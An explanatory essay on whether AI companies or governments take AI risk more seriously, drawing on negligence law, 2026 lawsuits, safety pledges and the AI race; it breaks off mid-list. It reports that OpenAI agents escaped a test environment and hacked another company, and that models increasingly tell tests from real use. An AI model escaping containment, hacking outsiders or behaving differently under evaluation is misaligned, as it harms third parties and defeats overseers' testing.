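# Do AI companies take safety as seriously as governments do?

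## What it means to take AI risk seriously

General-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is software that can do many kinds of task, including writing text, programming, making pictures and operating a computer. A few companies build the models behind these products, and people disagree about whether those companies take the dangers as seriously as governments do. Some critics say companies neglect the safety of what they sell and leave the state to worry about society. Others reply that companies do more than governments, that both overlook the same dangers, or that existing law already deals with the problem. People in this debate often mean different things by "safety", "government" and "seriously", so these terms need to be defined first.

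### Who the actors are

General-purpose AI developers, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, build models. Deployers use AI systems in their own work or products, whoever built the model. An airline whose customer-service chatbot runs on an OpenAI model is a deployer. OpenAI is both, since it builds the GPT models and runs ChatGPT. The distinction matters when something goes wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, points out that responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users, and that a harm is hard to trace to any one design choice.

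In government, legislatures write laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, and regulators enforce them. Courts decide who pays after an injury, and they don't need a special AI law to do it. American companies already owe a duty of reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, according to Lawfare, a legal publication.

Public AI safety institutes are newer. These government bodies test models and study their dangers. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), and has since changed its name. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes voluntary agreements with developers.

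"Government" is therefore several actors with different powers, and they differ in how strict they are with AI companies. The White House has looked more lenient than the courts. In August 2026 it finalised a voluntary scheme for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). Two months earlier the state of Florida was already suing OpenAI. Courts had also refused to extend to chatbots the protection of Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, as Stan reported in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026).

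AI companies also differ in how seriously they take safety. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on their safety practices. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so its grades may be harsh, but the differences between companies are still informative. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Mistral came last even though the European Union is a leader in AI safety regulation, which counts against the idea that strict governments produce careful companies. People within a company can also disagree about safety. The index recommends that OpenAI's leaders lose the ability to override the company's own Safety Advisory Group.

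### Three kinds of risk

Product harm is injury or loss to users or third parties from an AI product already on the market. For example, Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a lawsuit in which a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lung.

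Societal risk is harm spread over many people or institutions, such as job loss, disinformation or concentrated power. For example, a marketing firm might stop hiring junior writers because a chatbot now produces the first drafts. The chatbot has worked as intended and nobody has a claim against its maker, but if thousands of firms do the same, new writers may have nowhere to start. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment in the early evidence, but found signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some AI-exposed occupations, including writing.

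Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that people misuse AI or lose control of it, causing mass death or comparable damage. For example, a chatbot that helps a biology student fix a failed laboratory procedure could give the same help to someone trying to grow a pathogen. In 2025, several developers could not rule out, after testing, that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards.

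These kinds overlap, and Bengio and colleagues sort risks differently, mainly by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and effects of widespread use. Sorting by who gets hurt, and on what scale, is more useful here because an actor can work hard on one kind and ignore another. A developer's safety framework is a published policy that describes the dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models acting autonomously, and only a minority cover harms such as large-scale discrimination or child sexual exploitation. The American institute has a similar focus, for which NIST gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. A lawyer for the pastor and a biosecurity expert could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same company, both with good evidence.

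### From training to release

A developer first "pre-trains" a model, running enormous amounts of text, images and other data through it for weeks or months until it has learned general patterns. In "post-training", the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, testing it between rounds until the results meet the developer's specifications. The developer then combines the model with a chat window, filters and other software, and releases the product to the public or to other companies. During deployment, the developer monitors how people use the model and corrects faults.

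Taking AI risk seriously depends in large part on whether test results can delay a release. A launch-blocking test stops the release if the model fails it, while the results of other tests are only recorded. Passing does not guarantee that a model is safe. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until after release.

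### Four signs of attention

Outsiders have to judge how seriously an organisation takes a risk from what it does and their best guess at what it gave up to do it. A 2023 brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, focuses on "costly signals", which are statements or actions that would hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backed down. The brief is mostly about how states read each other's intentions, but one of its case studies covers companies that release language models, and the idea applies well to this question. One way to apply it is to rank signs of attention to a risk by how much the organisation gave up or stands to lose.

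An actor's words, including its principles, speeches and names, are the easiest sign of seriousness to produce, and they are only weak evidence of it. The National (2026) reported that NIST renamed its AI Safety Consortium the Artificial Intelligence Consortium in 2026 to reflect new goals, including innovation and adoption. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute judged that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation.

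Research and spending take more commitment than words, and by that measure the American government looks rather different. In October 2026, after "safety" had also been dropped from the institute's name, Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks that it had developed with the institute. FedScoop reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject, and that Scale put 600 questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends to roughly 30 models. So the government changed its vocabulary but kept working on at least one danger. For companies, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimates that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. That is a columnist's estimate, and any such count depends on who qualifies, since an engineer who stops a chatbot from inventing facts is doing both safety work and product work.

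The next sign of seriousness is what an actor binds itself or others to. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says an actor makes a commitment only when going back on it would be impossible or would greatly harm the actor. Many company promises are weaker than that. CSET still counts public promises as a way of "tying hands", because breaking them damages a reputation, though how much is an open question. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on their promises using what they had publicly disclosed, and the average was 53 percent. Unlike a company that binds itself, a government that passes an AI law mostly places the burden on others. A strict law is therefore strong evidence that a government cares about a risk only if the law endangers something else the government wanted, such as growth or a lead over a rival country.

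The strongest of the four signs is what an actor gives up when safety conflicts with another goal. A company might hold back a finished model while a competitor takes its customers. The Future of Life Institute found that four of the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came near a stated danger limit, some by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. The extra safeguards of 2025 are an intermediate case, because the developers took on the expense of the safeguards but still released their models. Governments face the same kind of conflict, sometimes within one office. NIST's institute must both evaluate dangerous abilities and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Such sacrifices are rare, and they are hard to see from outside because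 a delay for safety looks much like a delay to fix bugs.

The signs can conflict within one organisation, so an admirer and a critic could both describe it accurately. Imagine a company called Larkspur that makes a homework chatbot for teenagers. Its published principles put child safety first. It employs a dozen people to test how the chatbot responds to a distressed user over a long conversation, which is decent for a firm of its size. However, its release policy only requires managers to "consider" the test results. When a rival announces a similar product, Larkspur ships three weeks early with the long-conversation tests half done. Larkspur takes safety seriously going by the first two signs, but on the third it has promised very little, and on the fourth it gave up nothing.

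### Neglect, ignorance and bad luck

Whether Larkspur neglected safety is a further question. Neglect means failing to take a precaution that was known, available and worth its cost. This is close to how American courts think about negligence. In a 1947 case about a barge that sank in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand proposed a test that *Unsettled Law* (2024) applies to AI developers. Write *B* for the burden of the precaution, *P* for the probability of the harm and *L* for the size of the loss. A party that skips the precaution is negligent if

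*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose that finishing the tests would have cost Larkspur $2 million in lost sales. Suppose also that there was a 10 percent chance of the tests finding a fault that the company could have fixed, and that would otherwise do $50 million worth of harm. The precaution was then worth $5 million on average, and skipping it was neglect, whether or not any teenager came to harm. If the chance was 1 percent, the precaution was worth only $500,000. Shipping was then a reasonable bet, and it stays one even if the fault turns up and someone is hurt. (Putting a price on a hurt teenager is crude, but so is any other way of comparing injuries with delays.)

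Common practice is a poor defence for neglecting a precaution. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand's court held a tugboat's owners at fault for not having a working radio receiver, although most tugboats went without one. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) applies the case to AI. *Operational Agency* (2026) quotes Hand's explanation that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A company that compares well with its competitors may therefore still fall short.

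Ignorance is different from neglect, but only up to a point. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) explains that the law does not punish people for harm they could not possibly have foreseen. It describes an old case in which a young man was cleaning his employer's coin-operated machines with gasoline, in a room with a lighted gas heater, when a rat caught fire and set off an explosion. Nobody could have foreseen that a rat would start the fire, but the employer was still liable because fire was an obvious danger of using gasoline near a flame.

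OpenAI is now making this type of argument in response to a lawsuit in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. How foreseeable the risk was depends largely on how one describes it. OpenAI may well have had no way to foresee this gunman, but it was much easier to predict that some users would discuss planned violence with a chatbot.

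An actor can also be ignorant because it chose not to look. Larkspur's managers can hardly use ignorance of a fault as an excuse when they cut short the test that would have found it. The excuse is even weaker for experts, since the law holds a professional developer to the care of a prudent expert in the field. It is somewhat stronger for governments. Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025), in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, describe technical expertise as concentrated in a handful of companies while the US government tries to catch up. But a government can hire experts and demand information, and if it knows it is behind and does neither, its ignorance starts to look like neglect too.

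Having to pay for a harm doesn't prove neglect either. Some activities carry "strict liability", which means that whoever causes harm must pay even if they took every reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues that developing the most advanced AI should be treated in much the same way. Companies also settle lawsuits for many reasons, so a settlement alone doesn't show that a company was careless.

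The definition works best for product harm, where there is a victim, a product and some record of similar injuries. *Unsettled Law* notes that even there, it is unclear which precautions are reasonable for a technology with so many uses. The definition fits societal risk less well because negligence law deals mainly with injury to people and property. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan wants courts to cover some economic and emotional injuries, but that still would not help the writer nobody hired.

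The definition is hardest to apply to catastrophic risk. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion and a precaution against it costs $1 billion. The precaution is worth taking if it lowers the probability of the disaster by more than one in ten thousand, but nobody can measure a probability that small for an event that has never happened. Two careful people can therefore agree on everything a company has done and still disagree about whether it is neglectful, because they estimate that number differently. They may also disagree about which precautions count. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a claimant under current law has to identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and not building or deploying the system doesn't qualify. Many of the companies' sharpest critics have that precaution in mind.

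## The views that AI companies fall short

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits asked a court to stop five AI companies from building more powerful models, a precaution that negligence law doesn't cover. Their suit reflects a common view among the companies' critics that companies neglect safety because it costs them sales, so public authorities have to ensure it. Other critics also blame governments. They say that companies and states neglect the same risks because both believe they are in a race they must not lose.

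### Companies won't pay for safety unless someone makes them

Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), the plaintiffs want the judge to forbid any system more capable than the best each company had on the day of the filing. They also want to stop AI systems from independently researching more capable AI. Existing chatbots could presumably stay online, but they would stop getting smarter.

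The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. Two are developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to the public's health or enjoyment.

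Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. They probably say this because private parties can use the unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property themselves. The groups sued while the White House was encouraging companies to police themselves and Congress had not regulated AI.

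Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with pages of warnings from the people who run the industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, said in 2015 that AI would most likely end the world, and that there would be great companies in the meantime. The plaintiffs agree that "Defendants are not wrong", and add that the developers do not fully understand their systems and have no reliable way to control them. Their main example is an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) got out of a test environment and hacked another company.

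If neglect means skipping a precaution that was known, available and worth its cost, these quotations help to show the first of these, because a company that has warned of catastrophe can hardly say later that nobody could have foreseen one. Altman's quotation is weaker evidence than some of the others, since it is eleven years old and may have been half a joke. The plaintiffs also cite Anthropic's warning, in the filing for its stock market listing, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That is a more serious admission because a company is legally accountable for what it tells investors, although lawyers write such filings to list every risk they can think of.

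The quotations are much weaker evidence that the benefits of stopping outweigh the drawbacks, or that a judge has the power to order it. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of danger persuasive but thinks the case for this particular order is considerably harder to make. Not fully understanding a system is different from being unable to control it, and society permits aircraft and medicines whose effects nobody can predict with certainty. The comparison also helps the plaintiffs, because regulators have to approve an aircraft or a medicine before anyone can sell it, and the plaintiffs complain that AI companies approve their own systems.

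No company had filed a defence by the day after the suit. Meta declined to comment and the others had not responded, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The closest thing to an answer is OpenAI's response to a similar request from Florida, which in September asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI's spokesperson said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place. The spokesperson also conceded a good deal to the critics by saying that governments have an important role in setting safety standards, but said that these should apply to the entire industry and "not just one company".

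Six days after the suit, a different group of critics challenged Anthropic, the company with the best reputation for safety. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the Center accused Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, dropping its promises to pause unilaterally, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

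More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, according to *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include the founder of Irreplaceable and a co-founder of the Heat Initiative, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Such a mixed group could not have agreed on much, and the statement does not ask for any law. The signatories also accuse Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". So they support the claim that commerce distorts a company's attention to safety, but not necessarily the conclusion that governments should take over.

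The signatories also argue that a reputation for safety is worth money, because it attracts investors, employees and public goodwill. This complicates the idea that safety reduces sales. Anthropic's listing raised more than $81 billion, though nobody can say how much of that its reputation brought in. If the signatories are right, companies have good commercial reasons to talk about safety and to pay for the cheaper kinds, but not to take precautions that would lose them more than the reputation is worth, such as letting a rival get ahead.

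Amodei told the crowd at the listing that an "obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). This is a weak answer to the three charges because it repeats the branding that the signatories object to.

Put together, the case for public authority has these premises:

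- The most advanced AI systems could cause a catastrophe, and their developers can't reliably prevent it.
- The developers know this.
- They won't take expensive precautions unless somebody makes them.
- Courts, legislatures or regulators can make them, and would do more good than harm by it.
- No company has the right to expose the public to such a danger for its own gain.

The claim about rights is moral and the others are empirical, although the claim about catastrophe is partly a forecast. Most of the disagreement with the companies is about whether they take expensive precautions unprompted. If they did, there would be much less need to compel them. The strongest evidence against these views would be a record of developers regularly holding back profitable models for safety, without pressure from a court or law. OpenAI's pause isn't clearly such a case, because the company announced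 it after Florida had gone to the judge.

### Companies and governments are both racing

In 2023, Amodei gave Congress a better answer to the charge of racing than the one he gave at the listing. He said that pausing American AI development would only hand power to adversaries with different values. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, quotes this in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) as one example of an idea that has spread through both companies and governments. Abiri calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, and that winning will make it more secure.

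Abiri sums up this belief as "win first, tidy up later". Those who hold it think a country must reach the most advanced AI before its rivals do, and secure its lead before treaties or international norms can erode it. They see rules that slow domestic developers as a danger in themselves, and think every month gained does more for national security than any oversight could. They accept some harm to privacy and security along the way because they expect the winner to be able to impose rules later from a position of strength.

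US Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style regulation. The same year, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which did not become law. Companies made similar arguments when the government asked for advice on its AI plans. OpenAI warned that state rules could undermine national security, Google wanted federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models, and Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment. But OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted federal agencies to work with them on security, including by testing powerful systems.

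Abiri sees a comparable pattern in China, where the evidence is more circumstantial because the government deliberates in private. President Xi Jinping has urged the country to take the lead in core AI technologies. In 2023 China dropped a plan to license every generative AI service in advance, which observers attributed to its wish to support the industry. But it kept security assessments, algorithm registration and strict content rules. China seems to have given up fairly little oversight of AI, which suggests that it does so less readily than the United States.

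Abiri asks whether deregulation would deliver the security its supporters promise, without disputing that AI poses national security problems or spending time on whether "arms race" is a good metaphor. Deregulation could deliver that security only if three things were true.

For deregulation to be worthwhile, the lead it brings would have to last. Suppose a country drops its safety tests and so releases a powerful model six months before its rival. Six months later the rival has an equally good model, but the untested one is still running in banks and hospitals. Abiri thinks AI works roughly this way because it is software, which spreads quickly, and cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months. If so, a country that deregulates would be giving up lasting protection for a few months of advantage.

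Dropping regulation would also gain little unless it slows developers down a great deal. Abiri answers that good rules often help. With clear rules, a company knows what it may build and what it will have to pay for, while uncertain liability makes it hesitate. Companies report that well-designed governance makes development smoother, and investors favour regulated markets. Abiri also credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. This argument is probably the weakest part of the case as it applies to AI. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation is about environmental rules, and a rule that makes a factory cleaner may not have much in common with one that holds back a model for months of testing. The argument also depends heavily on the rules being well designed, and few people defend badly designed ones.

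Finally, the case for racing ahead without safeguards requires that doing so make a country safer on balance. Abiri considers this over three periods, taken from Amodei's testimony to Congress. In the near term, the main threats are cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation, and deregulation removes checks on where content comes from and the legal liability that would restrain these threats. In the medium term, AI could help small groups make biological weapons that once needed a state laboratory. Governments could make this harder by screening DNA orders and testing models for dangerous abilities, but not if they have dismantled the offices that do this work. In the long term, a country racing towards AI that matches human intelligence may deploy a system it cannot control. These dangers would threaten the country that won the race as well as everyone else.

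Abiri argues that if deregulation doesn't make even the deregulating country safer, that country should keep its safeguards whatever its rival does, without waiting for a treaty. This is a bolder claim than the common description of such a race as a trap, in which both sides would be better off slowing down but neither dares to go first. The argument is convincing for dangers that a country can reduce by regulating at home, such as a faulty system in its own banks, but less so for a pathogen that somebody designs with a rival's unregulated model, since domestic AI rules would not apply to that model.

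Some of those involved may also not believe in the race. Abiri accepts that the worries about national security are more than a cover for commercial interests, but also thinks the idea of a race survives because it offers companies freedom from oversight and gives politicians a simple story. If companies mostly use the race as an excuse, their motive is commercial, and a government that recognized this could regulate them. If officials believe in the race too, handing safety over to the state moves the problem from companies to government.

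The case against racing comes down to four premises:

- Companies and governments both accept less safety in order to win a race.
- A lead that a country gains by dropping safeguards soon disappears.
- Well-designed safeguards cost little speed.
- The dangers that get through without safeguards outweigh whatever the lead was worth.

All of these claims are empirical except the one about which risks outweigh others, which combines forecasts with a value judgement. Two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether a rival's dominance would be worse than, say, a slightly higher chance of an engineered pandemic.

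Proof that a short lead can become permanent would weaken Abiri's argument most. The most likely way for that to happen is recursive self-improvement. If AI systems sped up AI research enough, a company that was six months ahead might keep extending its lead, and an early start would matter far more than Abiri allows. The signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* fear this kind of concentration of power, so anyone who agrees with both them and Abiri has to explain how such a brief lead could be so dangerous. Even a permanent lead would make a country secure only if it could control the AI it had built, and Abiri doubts that a country racing without safeguards could.

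## The views that companies do enough, or more than governments

The leaders of the biggest AI companies spent much of 2026 asking for help to slow down, which competition to build AI faster doesn't explain on its own. Some people conclude that these companies take the dangers at least as seriously as governments do. Others think the calls for new rules are a mistake, because courts, customers and competitors already punish companies whose products do harm.

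### Companies worried first

Defenders of the companies can argue that they started working on safety long before governments did. Amodei was working on the risks of AI in 2016, before Anthropic existed. Developers wrote the first safety frameworks when no law required them. California and New York now require them, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Anthropic wants lawmakers to also require regular risk reports and reviews by independent evaluators. Companies also employ most of the specialists, so they are often the first to see a new danger.

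AI companies have also asked for rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes plans for regulating the most advanced models that the heads of three leading developers published within five weeks of each other in the summer of 2026. Amodei wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block releases from the day it starts work. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, prefers a body like FINRA, which American stockbrokers fund and the federal government oversees. The new body's reviews would be voluntary at first. Altman proposes a US-led forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would certify countries as well as companies. In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing, incident reporting and launch-blocking tests, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

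Amodei complained in June that government action was at least a year behind the technology. Some people in politics seem to agree. A letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) urged developers to negotiate a verifiable limit on their own pace, because AI would probably advance faster than governments could act.

The companies' calls for a slowdown are the most striking evidence for this view, but they come with conditions. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause work on the most advanced, or "frontier", models. Anthropic expected to slow or pause its own work if other developers near the frontier, in several countries, did so "in a verifiable manner". The next month, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). They asked the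 US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, but not to use them yet. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. On 12 September, the four biggest developers all backed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

The conditions are reasonable in themselves. Even if all developers would prefer a slower race, each loses by slowing down alone. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An offer to slow down if others do solves the problem only if developers can check on each other. Otherwise, any of them could accept the deal and secretly continue at the same pace.

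Checking is the difficult part. Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that the world took decades to build the equipment and trust behind arms control treaties. "We don't have that long", it adds. By Anthropic's account, the conditions for its promise may not be met in time, so it might never have to keep it. Companies would also take a legal risk by arranging a pause among themselves. Under US antitrust law, some agreements between competitors to limit output are illegal whatever the reasons for them, and Lawfare warns that a detailed pause might count as one. Altman has said that OpenAI can work on safety without waiting for an antitrust exemption or a new law, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), but that doesn't settle whether it could agree a pause with Anthropic.

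A company can make a conditional offer sincerely or cynically, and one way to tell which is to see whether it does anything to bring the conditions about. Anthropic has some evidence in its favour. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, whatever other companies did. Such evaluators could eventually confirm to each company that the others had slowed down. OpenAI said it would follow. But this is the only part of Amodei's three-step plan that Anthropic can carry out alone, and it requires fairly little sacrifice. The rest depends on coordination within the industry and between governments, including authoritarian ones.

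The offer also seems to have narrowed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still wants a slower pace but calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive suggested that everyone slow down. A general slowdown might well hurt the leader less than it hurts the companies trying to catch up.

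The claim that legislatures ignored companies' requests for rules is weaker. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most advanced models, and OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic first opposed the bill too, then told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but "we are not certain of this", according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. The governor vetoed the bill. More recently Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat bills for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) treats the company's September request to Congress as a change of position. OpenAI may have had good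 reasons to change its mind, since its agents had hacked another company less than two months earlier, but it can hardly say that it wanted binding rules all along.

Employing the specialists doesn't help much if managers overrule them. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), agreed about the danger but thought the company was "trying its best". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's agents broke into other firms' computers.

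The companies sound more worried than the Trump administration. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said in September that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't. But that summer the administration, despite its dislike of regulation, had twice restricted or delayed access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI because it feared what hackers might do with them. The companies had been ready to release those models despite their own warnings.

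To conclude that companies are more serious than governments, one has to accept that:

- Company staff understand the dangers better than officials do.
- Managers act on what those staff tell them, even when it is expensive.
- Governments turned down workable rules that companies sincerely wanted.
- A company that slowed down alone would mostly help less careful rivals.

The claim about managers matters most, and an unconditional delay that hurt the company would be stronger evidence for it than essays. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue or a good part of its lead "at many points". OpenAI paused parts of its development after its agents escaped, though it still released GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model, in early September.

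### Existing law and markets are enough

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding". According to Basu, the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called the accord only "a start".

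The case against stricter rules is that companies already have plenty of reasons to be careful. A company that sells a defective product may have to pay the people it injures, and consumer law forbids it to mislead buyers about what the product does. Customers can switch to a more reliable competitor, and a bad reputation makes it harder to sell and to hire. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned". Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies that stricter rules would slow down. Some technology leaders also resent the suggestion that their companies can't ensure safety on their own, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026).

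Amodei, who wants more regulation, gives one of the better accounts of how reputation works. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in telling this anecdote, but the mechanism is plausible. It works only for practices that recruits can see, though, and they wouldn't know if a company quietly skipped a test.

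More official attention would also have drawbacks. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks says Amodei wants "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. The biggest developers already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. For that reason, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* casts suspicion on Amodei's warnings, which it says "conveniently" hurt competitors. Delay can also lead to deaths. In his essay asking for a slower pace, Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

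In response to Sacks, Fortune argued that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Airlines are a good example. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, told the Associated Press that people don't tolerate airline crashes but do tolerate significant AI failures. Airlines have about as strong a reputational reason to avoid crashes as any business could have, yet governments still inspect their aircraft.

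The French developer Mistral has another reason to distrust central control. When the Future of Life Institute ranked it last in July 2026, Mistral replied that its models are "open weight", meaning that it publishes the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and change it. Customers therefore decide how to adapt and use the model, and can build the safety controls they need. Mistral told Axios that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" was also a risk. However, it had not answered the institute's survey, where it could have described its approach.

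Mistral is right that a hospital knows its patients better than Mistral does, and outside researchers can examine an open model without permission. But a customer who can add a safeguard can also remove it, and Mistral can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Its reply reasonably addresses product harm in a well-run hospital, but not misuse by someone who wants help with a pathogen. The complaint about closed decisions applies more widely, and many of the companies' critics share it. It is a good argument for letting outsiders check a company's work, but those outsiders could just as well be public inspectors.

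Liability also disciplines companies less than it first appears to. Learned Hand's test weighs the burden of a precaution, *B*, against the whole of the expected harm, *P* × *L*. A company that cares only about its own bills will take the precaution only if

*B* < *P* × *L* × *q*

where *q* is the share of the harm that it expects to pay for. That share falls when victims can't show what hurt them, can't afford to sue or settle for too little. Take Larkspur, the imaginary chatbot maker, whose $2 million tests would have prevented $5 million worth of harm on average. If it expected to pay for only a quarter of that harm, because most families could never trace an injury to the chatbot, its expected bill would be $1.25 million. Skipping the tests would then be profitable, although it would still be neglect. Courts can raise *q* by awarding punitive damages, which are extra sums meant to punish,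 but nobody can count on getting them.

A catastrophe limits *q* even if everyone knows who caused it. Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. If a company worth $2 trillion caused a disaster that cost $10 trillion, selling the whole company would pay for at most a fifth of the damage. Once the damage exceeds what a company is worth, the threat of being sued gives it no extra reason to prevent a bigger disaster.

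The administration doesn't seem fully convinced that existing law and markets are enough. If they were, there would have been little need for an accord, and the accord itself mentions possible future "laws or regulations". Axios reports that officials privately admit a completely hands-off approach is untenable. The case for relying on existing law is most persuasive for ordinary product harm. It will look weaker if courts keep throwing out good claims because nobody can establish what a model did, and stronger if lawsuits get dangerous products fixed sooner than regulators do.

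### Where the four views disagree

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how many delayed cures a lower chance of catastrophe is worth. But the people who blame companies, those who blame the race, those who trust companies and those who trust existing law also disagree about five factual questions:

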